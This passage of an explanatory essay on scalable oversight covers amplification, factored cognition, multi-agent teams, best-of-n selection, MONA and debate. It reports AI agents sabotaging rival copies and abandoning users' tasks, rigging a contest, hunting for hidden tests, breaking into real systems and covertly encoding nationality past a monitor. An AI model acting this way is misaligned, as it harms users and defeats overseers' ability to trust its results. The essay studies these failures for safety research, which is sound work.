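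The copies can get further if they can use a piece of knowledge without understanding it. A copy that has never heard of a derivative can still follow the rule "multiply by the power, then lower the power by one" and turn 3x⁴ into 12x³, and another copy can check the multiplication. With enough such rules, a large group could carry out long calculations in relativity correctly. Choosing the best explanation for a confused student seems harder to reduce to rules, since it depends on what an equation means and where the student is likely to go wrong.

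In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how copies that also last a day could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. His copies start with arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. The Hessian is a table that describes how a network's error curves as its weights change. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries. The method uses the information in the table without writing the whole table out.

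Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. Acceleration gives people some grasp of a second derivative, but no similar metaphor seems to work here. He accepts that the copies could follow instructions that together make up an intelligent program, just as a person could run a program by moving slips of paper around. But then the program would do the inventing, and the copies would only carry out its steps.

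This would also undermine the main reason for using trustworthy people. If they don't understand the method or the thoughts that use it, they can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky compares the arrangement to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent replies. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the man can't make it order what he likes. Similarly, a bureaucracy of kind people might carry out a plan that none of them would approve of.

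Christiano concedes part of this in his replies. He agrees that well-meaning agents can unwittingly carry out a harmful search for solutions, and that amplification works only if it increases ability without carrying out such a search. He argues that misalignment comes from particular pressures toward bad results and that one can try to build each stage without those pressures, not that a system must be aligned because its parts are. He regards the rest as a factual disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and he proposed settling it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would expect different results.

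In the comments, Christiano also answers the point about calculus, arguing that people can distribute anything they can write down formally among many copies. One copy might represent one condition that a theory has to meet, and another copy a second condition, while others work out what follows from both. On this view, intuition mainly helps a mathematician reach conclusions faster than she would through formal steps, and speed hardly matters in HCH.

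Dividing the work among copies is a good way to check calculations but a less convincing way to find new ideas. A group could find a new method by trying every possible formula, but the search would be enormous and might turn up something that only looks good to the judges. Christiano accepts that danger and hopes that the copies could divide the judging too. The proposal then depends on whether copies who each see only a fragment can recognise a bad idea when none of them fully understands the search that produced it.

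Some skills may be hard to divide among copies for another reason. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is dangerously ill without being able to say how she knows. Asking one copy about the patient's skin and another about his breathing could miss whatever she was responding to. Christiano accepts that copies can't recover such a skill just by answering questions and would have to learn it again from cases. He cares whether they could learn it at all, given enough data.

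How much many copies can add depends heavily on how long each one lives. One critic in the same discussion thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match a single scientist working for a year. He doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless the ten million became "human transistors" in a machine they didn't understand. This suggests giving each copy as long as possible, but Yudkowsky explains that a system has to learn from examples of what the copies do, and nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month.

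### Experiments with people who see one piece

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can work in this way, which it called factored cognition. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The researchers wanted to find out whether these separate judgments would expose the bad arguments.

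An argument for a false claim must contain an error, and participants identified some of the implausible steps. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

Disagreement of this kind compounds quickly over the steps of an argument. If a participant wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, about 41% of sound five-step arguments will fail at some point. Having several people vote on each step would help, unless they all misread it in the same way. Film reviews are also much easier than relativity, because everyone already has the necessary concepts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether copies can together have an understanding that none of them has alone, but it does show that dividing the work can cause problems even when the subject is easy.

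Progress on harder tasks was slow. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's critique, a defender of the approach predicted good demonstrations on problems like Hessian-free optimization within a year or two. Two years later, someone asked about them and was told that work on easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than hoped.

### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

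Developers have meanwhile built teams of language models for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists early examples, including Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same task at once, and Claude Code, a programming tool that hands subtasks to subagents. These teams are a fairly direct test of Christiano's leaders and subagents, although their members usually share far more context than the people in Ought's experiment did.

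*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they exchanged messages, reported to a coordinator or did both. It held the computing budget fixed, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Financial analysis divides up well, since one agent can study a company's costs while another studies its sales. In the Minecraft task, each action changes which materials are available for the next, so plans that agents make separately soon go out of date. The agents also use part of a limited budget to tell one another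 what they have done.

Even if communication between copies takes no time, steps that must be done in sequence limit how much faster many copies can finish a job. If those steps take up a fifth of the time one copy needs, no number of copies can finish in less than that fifth. In the earlier example, every step in working out the patient's changing dose must follow the one before, so a hundred copies would be no faster than one.

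The same study found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent solved about 45% of a task, and that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately but only about fourfold when a coordinator could check their work. These figures are useful as rough guides, but the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explained only about half the variation in performance, and the 45% threshold may not hold for newer models. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) similarly advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

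Anthropic's experiments with larger groups had mixed results. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had the same instructions, separate machines and a forum where they could coordinate. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

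Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). But about half of the group's flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to stay. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Most of the group's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to look where flaws were easy to find. Independent agents could have been given the same freedom.

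The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Its members had built tools for themselves and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. Using both methods would probably find the most flaws, since fixed assignments force agents to search places that a group would pass over.

A missed flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work, but a mistake in building a computer game can, because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some were led by an agent acting as chief executive. The form of organisation made little difference, and all the games were bad.

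The models differed in how they worked together. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the finished program, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far more of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing substantial work on shared files. The share of accepted changes also tended to fall as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. Newer models were evidently better at avoiding conflicts, but the game's quality depended on taste and on seeing the game as a whole, and adding agents did not provide these.

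Copies of one model may not cooperate if their instructions conflict. In another experiment, three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another's work as deliberate interference. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. Sharing a decision rule didn't prevent this, because the rule was for each copy to complete its own task.

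With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

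## What changes when the copies can run experiments?

A doctor's copies share her false beliefs, so they are unlikely to correct those beliefs by voting or discussion. An experiment can correct them because its result doesn't depend on what the copies believe.

Suppose the doctor wants to know how much of a drug to give patients with weak kidneys. A lecturer once taught her that 40 mg is safe, so all her copies would vote for 40 mg. Instead of taking a vote, she has four copies each give a different dose (5, 10, 20 or 40 mg) to a small group of closely monitored patients. After a month, the copies measure blood pressure and kidney function. Kidney function has fallen only in the 40 mg group, and 20 mg has lowered blood pressure more than the smaller doses, so she chooses 20 mg. For a more exact answer, she can repeat the experiment with doses between 15 and 30 mg.

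If she had let the copies choose their own doses, they would all have tried 40 mg and had nothing to compare it with. The measurement also has to be free of the shared mistake. If the lecturer had taught her to misread the kidney test too, every copy would have reported that 40 mg was fine.

When these conditions hold, a good test can pick out the right answer even if only one copy in a thousand gives it.

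### Self-correction with and without feedback

Language models face a similar problem when they review their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. Outside feedback did help. For example, models fixed their programs much better when they saw the results of running them. *AhaPro* (2026) cites later work in which models made better corrections when told where the error was, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding it.

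Newer models do better alone, but mainly on answers that are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, review their answers without help, and answer again. Some of the questions were SAT problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Finding such a combination can take an enormous search, but a model can check one by going through the formula piece by piece. On these problems, the review removed about 66% of the errors on average. Checking an answer this way is in effect a small experiment, since the formula determines whether the answer is correct.

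The review changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems, but on up to 13.25% of the questions in other tests. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%, so the review slightly lowered its score. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, the model had no way to test a clue before using it. It replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

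### Many attempts and an imperfect test

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a success rate of only 1%, 300 attempts contain a success about 95% of the time.

Someone still has to find the right answer among the attempts. Suppose about 1% of attempts are right, and a test passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Of 300 attempts, about 3 right answers and 3 wrong ones would pass, so about half of the answers that pass would be wrong. Making more attempts doesn't change this proportion, because 30,000 attempts would produce about 300 right answers and 297 wrong ones that pass.

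In general, if the test passes a fraction f of wrong answers, the share of passing answers that are right is

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

A stricter test that passed only one wrong answer in a thousand would raise this share to 91%. But on a problem ten times as hard, where only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the share would fall back to half, so harder problems need stricter tests. If the problem has no solution, 300 attempts still have a 95% chance of producing something that passes the original test. A pass among that many attempts is therefore almost no evidence that the problem has a solution.

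Repeating the test helps if wrong answers pass by luck. Two independent tests, each with a 1% error rate, would pass one in 10,000 wrong answers, and 99% of the answers that passed both would be right. But a wrong answer that passes because of a flaw in the test will pass again. Tests can also reject right answers. *AhaPro* cites evidence that search in mathematical reasoning brings smaller gains when the checker ranks candidates badly or abandons a valid line of argument.

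### Choosing the highest score

Many tests give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the base rule A and keeps the one with the highest score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that this improves the average score. As with the policy improvement theorem, the guarantee covers the score, which may differ from what we want.

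The usual measure of how far selection moves the answers away from those of A is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers selected, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each one. It is 0 if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm.

The formula is easy to derive if no two answers tie. Let u be the fraction of A's answers that a given answer beats. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and the winner can come from any of the n draws. Selection therefore makes the answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over winning answers, which gives the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in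 general. For instance, if A gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is.

The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 at 10 attempts to 4.7 at 300 and 8.2 at 10,000. Best-of-n also can't make any kind of answer more than n times as likely. If one in a million of A's answers exploits a flaw in the score, the chance that 300 attempts include such an answer is at most 0.03%. Training a system on the score for many rounds has no such built-in limit.

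This limit doesn't help much when the flaw is easy to find. Over-optimization means pursuing an imperfect score so hard that real quality stops improving or gets worse. Suppose the doctor's copies suggest ways to lower a patient's blood pressure, and she chooses whichever gives the lowest reading. Most suggest drugs, but one in a hundred suggests measuring with a larger arm cuff, which lowers the reading more than any drug and does nothing for the patient. With 10 suggestions, there is about a 10% chance that the cuff is among them, so she will probably choose a good drug. With 300, the chance is 95%, and the patient will almost certainly get no treatment.

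Random error also misleads. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a typical error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points above their true value. Testing the winner again on new data would reveal that its score was inflated by luck. The doctor would need another kind of measurement to detect the effect of the larger cuff, because it would produce the same low reading next time.

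### Searches with exact tests

Experiments work best when the test is exact and easy to run. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a starting program, some instructions and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the system saves the best correct ones in a database for the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the selection also preserves some variety, for instance in program length and complexity, so the search is less likely to settle too early on one approach.

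One task was to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes and beat it for 14. For two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Exact algebra can show whether such a method works, so nearly all the proposals can be wrong without harming the result.

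AlphaEvolve can also improve the search itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model mostly wrote programs that searched for mathematical objects, instead of proposing the objects directly. Running a language model takes a lot of compute, but a search program it has written can try a huge number of possibilities with little compute.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested how far repeated attempts can go on unsolved mathematics, using 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

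Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the single-attempt test. The score was two because Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third solution from the original run. Astra's prices were about twice what the software had assumed, so that solution had actually cost $405.

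The additional attempts succeeded only on problems that Astra could already solve fairly often. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 other problems, and all of them failed. If each attempt had had a 3% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about one time in 200. If the chance had been 1%, they would all have failed about 18% of the time, so we can't tell whether Astra is unable to solve these problems or would solve most of them given 300 attempts at each. At $300 an attempt, finding out would cost $90,000 per problem. Epoch AI had earlier run the older GPT-5 model 32 times on another set of mathematics problems and concluded that a hundred more attempts would not produce many new solutions.

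By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. But a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of failures and the cost, nobody can tell whether a model solved a problem easily or after a thousand attempts.

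### Automated research

Most research has to rely on rougher measures than a proof checker. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to make small language models behave better. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, and send the model to a separate evaluator. The agent would then post the result on a forum, where the other agents could build on it.

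The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also improved results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A shortcut that raises one score is evidently less likely to raise several scores that measure the behaviour in different ways.

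Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of the lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The comparison is better evidence that testing many ideas works than that the agents had better ideas. The agents' ideas were very similar to one another. To stop the model agreeing with false beliefs, 98% of their methods trained it on its own more truthful answers.

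They also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the idea that a model can improve its successor, but the best version was chosen by its score on the same test, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

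Agents did much worse when they had to decide what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although the researchers had to fix one software bug for them. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

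The main weakness was the choice of experiments. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike those it has processed before. It tried six signals from inside the model, mostly on artificial data, and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. The other agent planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

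Both agents had plenty of feedback. They could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws the authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. An agent can learn from feedback that something is wrong, but it still has to think of something better to try.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own approaches to the questions. These biases probably didn't change the verdict, because the quality was so poor. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems on one of the papers. But Chen and colleagues got much better results with the same model that Kirgis and colleagues used. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already chosen what to measure, so the agents only had to improve the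 score.

### When the agent can influence the measurement

An agent aiming for a high score has an incentive to get around the test. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Cheating can have a much larger effect on results. The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In some tasks, the model looked for hidden tests or extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as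 successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

Experiments can also do harm before anyone sees the results. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed test runs in which AI agents broke into other organisations' real systems.

One response is to judge an action by how good it looks beforehand instead of by its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare the two approaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

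immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer bases its approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be, without looking at what the action led to. An agent trained this way gains nothing from an early action that makes a later score easier to earn, unless the overseer approves of that action. Christiano's Arthur, who takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest, is an early version of this idea.

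In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got the same feedback at each step, and the only change was that success in writing the program no longer rewarded choices made when writing the tests. The measured score was lower, but the programs were better.

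In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant more favourably than an English one with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA showed no such effect.

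However, the problem returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and scored the summary by the copy's success. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. Under MONA, an overseer can still learn from earlier experiments, but it can't base its approval of an action on what that action later caused.

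MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The overseer has to notice this, just as the doctor has to notice the larger cuff.

Having an overseer score actions beforehand can also discourage the agent's best ideas. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move that experts at first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer scoring the move beforehand would probably have marked it down, although a reward based on the game's result would have favored it. The agent could explain its plan before the overseer scores it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explaining gives the agent another way to win approval for a bad action.

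## How can the original check an enhanced version's reasoning?

Checked reasoning relies on arguments being easier to follow than to come up with. If AlphaGo had explained its famous move, an overseer might have followed the explanation, even though she could never have found the move herself.

The original examines the enhanced version's argument by its own standards, taking as much time as it can spare, and may ask questions. If it does not accept the argument, it keeps the decision it would have made alone.

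Suppose the doctor's later self, who has spent ten years on kidney disease, advises her to stop a patient's usual drug for two days before a scan. The later self argues that the dye for the scan strains the kidneys, that the drug makes the strain worse, and that this patient's blood pressure will stay safe for two days without it. The later self's experience doesn't count as a reason in itself, but the doctor can check the argument. She can look up how the dye and the drug affect the kidneys, and she can read in the patient's records what happened when he last missed his tablets.

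A check is sound if it rarely accepts a wrong conclusion, and complete if the enhanced version can get right conclusions accepted. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a doctor can make her check perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. She misses improvements if the check is incomplete, and if it is unsound she may make a mistake that she would have avoided by ignoring the advice.

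Soundness has to hold for the most misleading argument the enhanced version can find, not just for a typical one. Suppose the doctor wrongly accepts only one bad argument in a hundred. An enhanced version that can test hundreds of bad arguments on a copy of her will very probably find one that she accepts.

### Checking a factorisation

Some conclusions come with a check that nobody can fool. To find the prime factors of 8,633 by hand, we might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until we reach 89, the 24th prime. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only one multiplication.

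The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number used to test factoring methods. Trying primes in order could take more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Better methods need far fewer steps, but no known method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If an enhanced version proposed two factors, the original could multiply them in a fraction of a second and compare the product with RSA-2048. This check would never reject the right pair or accept a wrong one, even if the enhanced version were hostile and the original did not know how it had found the factors.

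In computer science, NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Many important conclusions don't have such a proof. For example, no single fact establishes that a plan has no serious side effects, because that depends on everything that could go wrong.

### What a spot check misses

If an argument is too long to read, the original can check a sample of its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. Ten random checks will miss the false step 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the original would have to check 950 steps. If 200 of the steps were false, ten checks would find at least one about 89% of the time. A few spot checks can therefore detect careless reasoning, but they will probably miss a single fatal error in an otherwise careful argument.

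The original also has to understand the steps it checks. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) imagine a proof that runs to thousands of pages in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. A single step may contain several terms she doesn't know. She might still be able to check that the step follows logically, much as a copy that has never learned calculus can apply a rule for derivatives, but she couldn't tell whether the definitions were sensible.

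Her own standards may also be wrong. The doctor who shares the lecturer's false belief about kidneys may reject a correct argument for a lower dose, however carefully she checks it.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

The original can ask random questions, which test the reasoning better than a spot check does. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power asks a much more powerful prover questions that make a false claim almost impossible to defend.

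Suppose the enhanced doctor claims that two recordings of a heartbeat differ, though they sound identical to the original doctor. The original tosses a coin in private to choose a recording, plays it, and asks which one it was. If the recordings were identical, the enhanced version could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the original has excellent evidence of a difference she can't hear, but she still doesn't know whether it is a sign of disease.

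Interactive proofs can also check enormous calculations. Suppose the prover claims to have added up the values of a formula for every combination of 0s and 1s. For a small case, let

g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy.

Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. The prover first has to add up the values over y and give the result as a formula in x:

s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 7x + 1.

The original checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random number, say 500, and finds that s(500) and g(500, 0) + g(500, 1) both equal 3,501.

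If the prover had falsely claimed a total of 10, it would have needed a false formula, such as 8x + 1, to pass the first check. But 8x + 1 and 7x + 1 are equal only when x is 0. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a number chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities exposes the false claim at least 99.9% of the time. With 40 variables instead of two, there are over a trillion combinations, but the original needs only 40 rounds of questions and one calculation with the full formula at the end.

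Spot checks can miss the error in an ordinary argument because it may be in only one step. This method works because a false formula is wrong almost everywhere. Interactive proofs can provably handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an extremely long time.

The drawback is that someone has to write the whole calculation as an exact formula, which nobody can do for a doctor's judgment that a patient looks ill. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that anyone could extend the method to human judgment, since they would essentially have to "read the code" behind that judgment.

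### Setting two enhanced versions against each other

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second enhanced version to find flaws in the first one's argument. In their debate game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

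"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it's warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the most damaging reply available rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, so the judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. A debater who abandons that line loses, even if Hawaii would have been better than either place.

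A good opponent can lead the judge to an error that spot checks would almost certainly miss. Suppose Alice claims an exact count of the primes among the first trillion numbers. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and so on. After about 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

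Irving and colleagues proved that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. We can state every such problem as the question of whether Alice has an opening move in a game such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another good move, and so on until they reach a position that the judge can easily score. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether an expert's move was good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game to the end.

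The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge can decide the debate by reading at most 23 bits of it.

These theorems assume a judge who applies a simple rule correctly and debaters who play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the link to real debates an analogy, and they worry that people may favour the side they already agree with. If so, it might help to take a majority vote of several judges, train judges better, or limit debate to questions that people judge well. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges.

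The debaters' incentives can also depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether the number of debaters is even or odd. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents who know which of two answers is true. Each agent mainly wants the judge to choose its answer, but would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The true answer is slightly easier to support. With two agents, the true answer wins a tie, so both answer honestly. With three, there can't be a tie, so the true answer loses its advantage and all three lie. The same pattern holds for larger even and odd numbers. The model is much simpler than a real debate, but it gives a reason not to assume that more debaters are always better.

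### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. Real debaters will often know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They discovered how serious it was when they tested debate with people, mostly on physics questions.

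Their simplest example uses RSA-2048. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. He picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to be sure of picking a false one she would have to locate the factors, which nobody can do. If she has an even chance of choosing correctly each time he divides a range, the chance that the remaining range contains a factor after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

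The honest critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step he examines is probably fine, so he can't tell which critic is lying.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would cause much trouble, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on claims nobody can verify. They were more worried about the physics questions, because for every one they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. To defend a doubtful answer, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues from that claim, then defends it in the same way. After several rounds, he is either defending something true or has accumulated enough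 false claims to support almost anything, even if he doesn't know which of them are false.

The honest arguments were long too. One had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may know the answer from having seen hundreds of cases, but that isn't an argument a layperson can check. The argument she builds for the judge may be so different from her real reasons that her expertise doesn't help her find flaws in it.

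Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust only arguments that would survive random checking. Such an argument is either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many false steps. These arguments can settle a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano believe this class excludes many important decisions.

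Doubly-efficient debate could avoid the problem by making the debater write out the entire argument in steps that a human can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the side with the right answer then has the higher expected payoff, even when its computing time is limited. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument may be far too long to write out, even if the AI system reached its answer quickly.

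### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make the critic's job easier. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, alone and in combination with the others, rather than find a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim, and Bob gives new estimates. If these contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, she earns a reward in proportion to the gap. In the last round, they compare Bob's estimate with a human's judgment.

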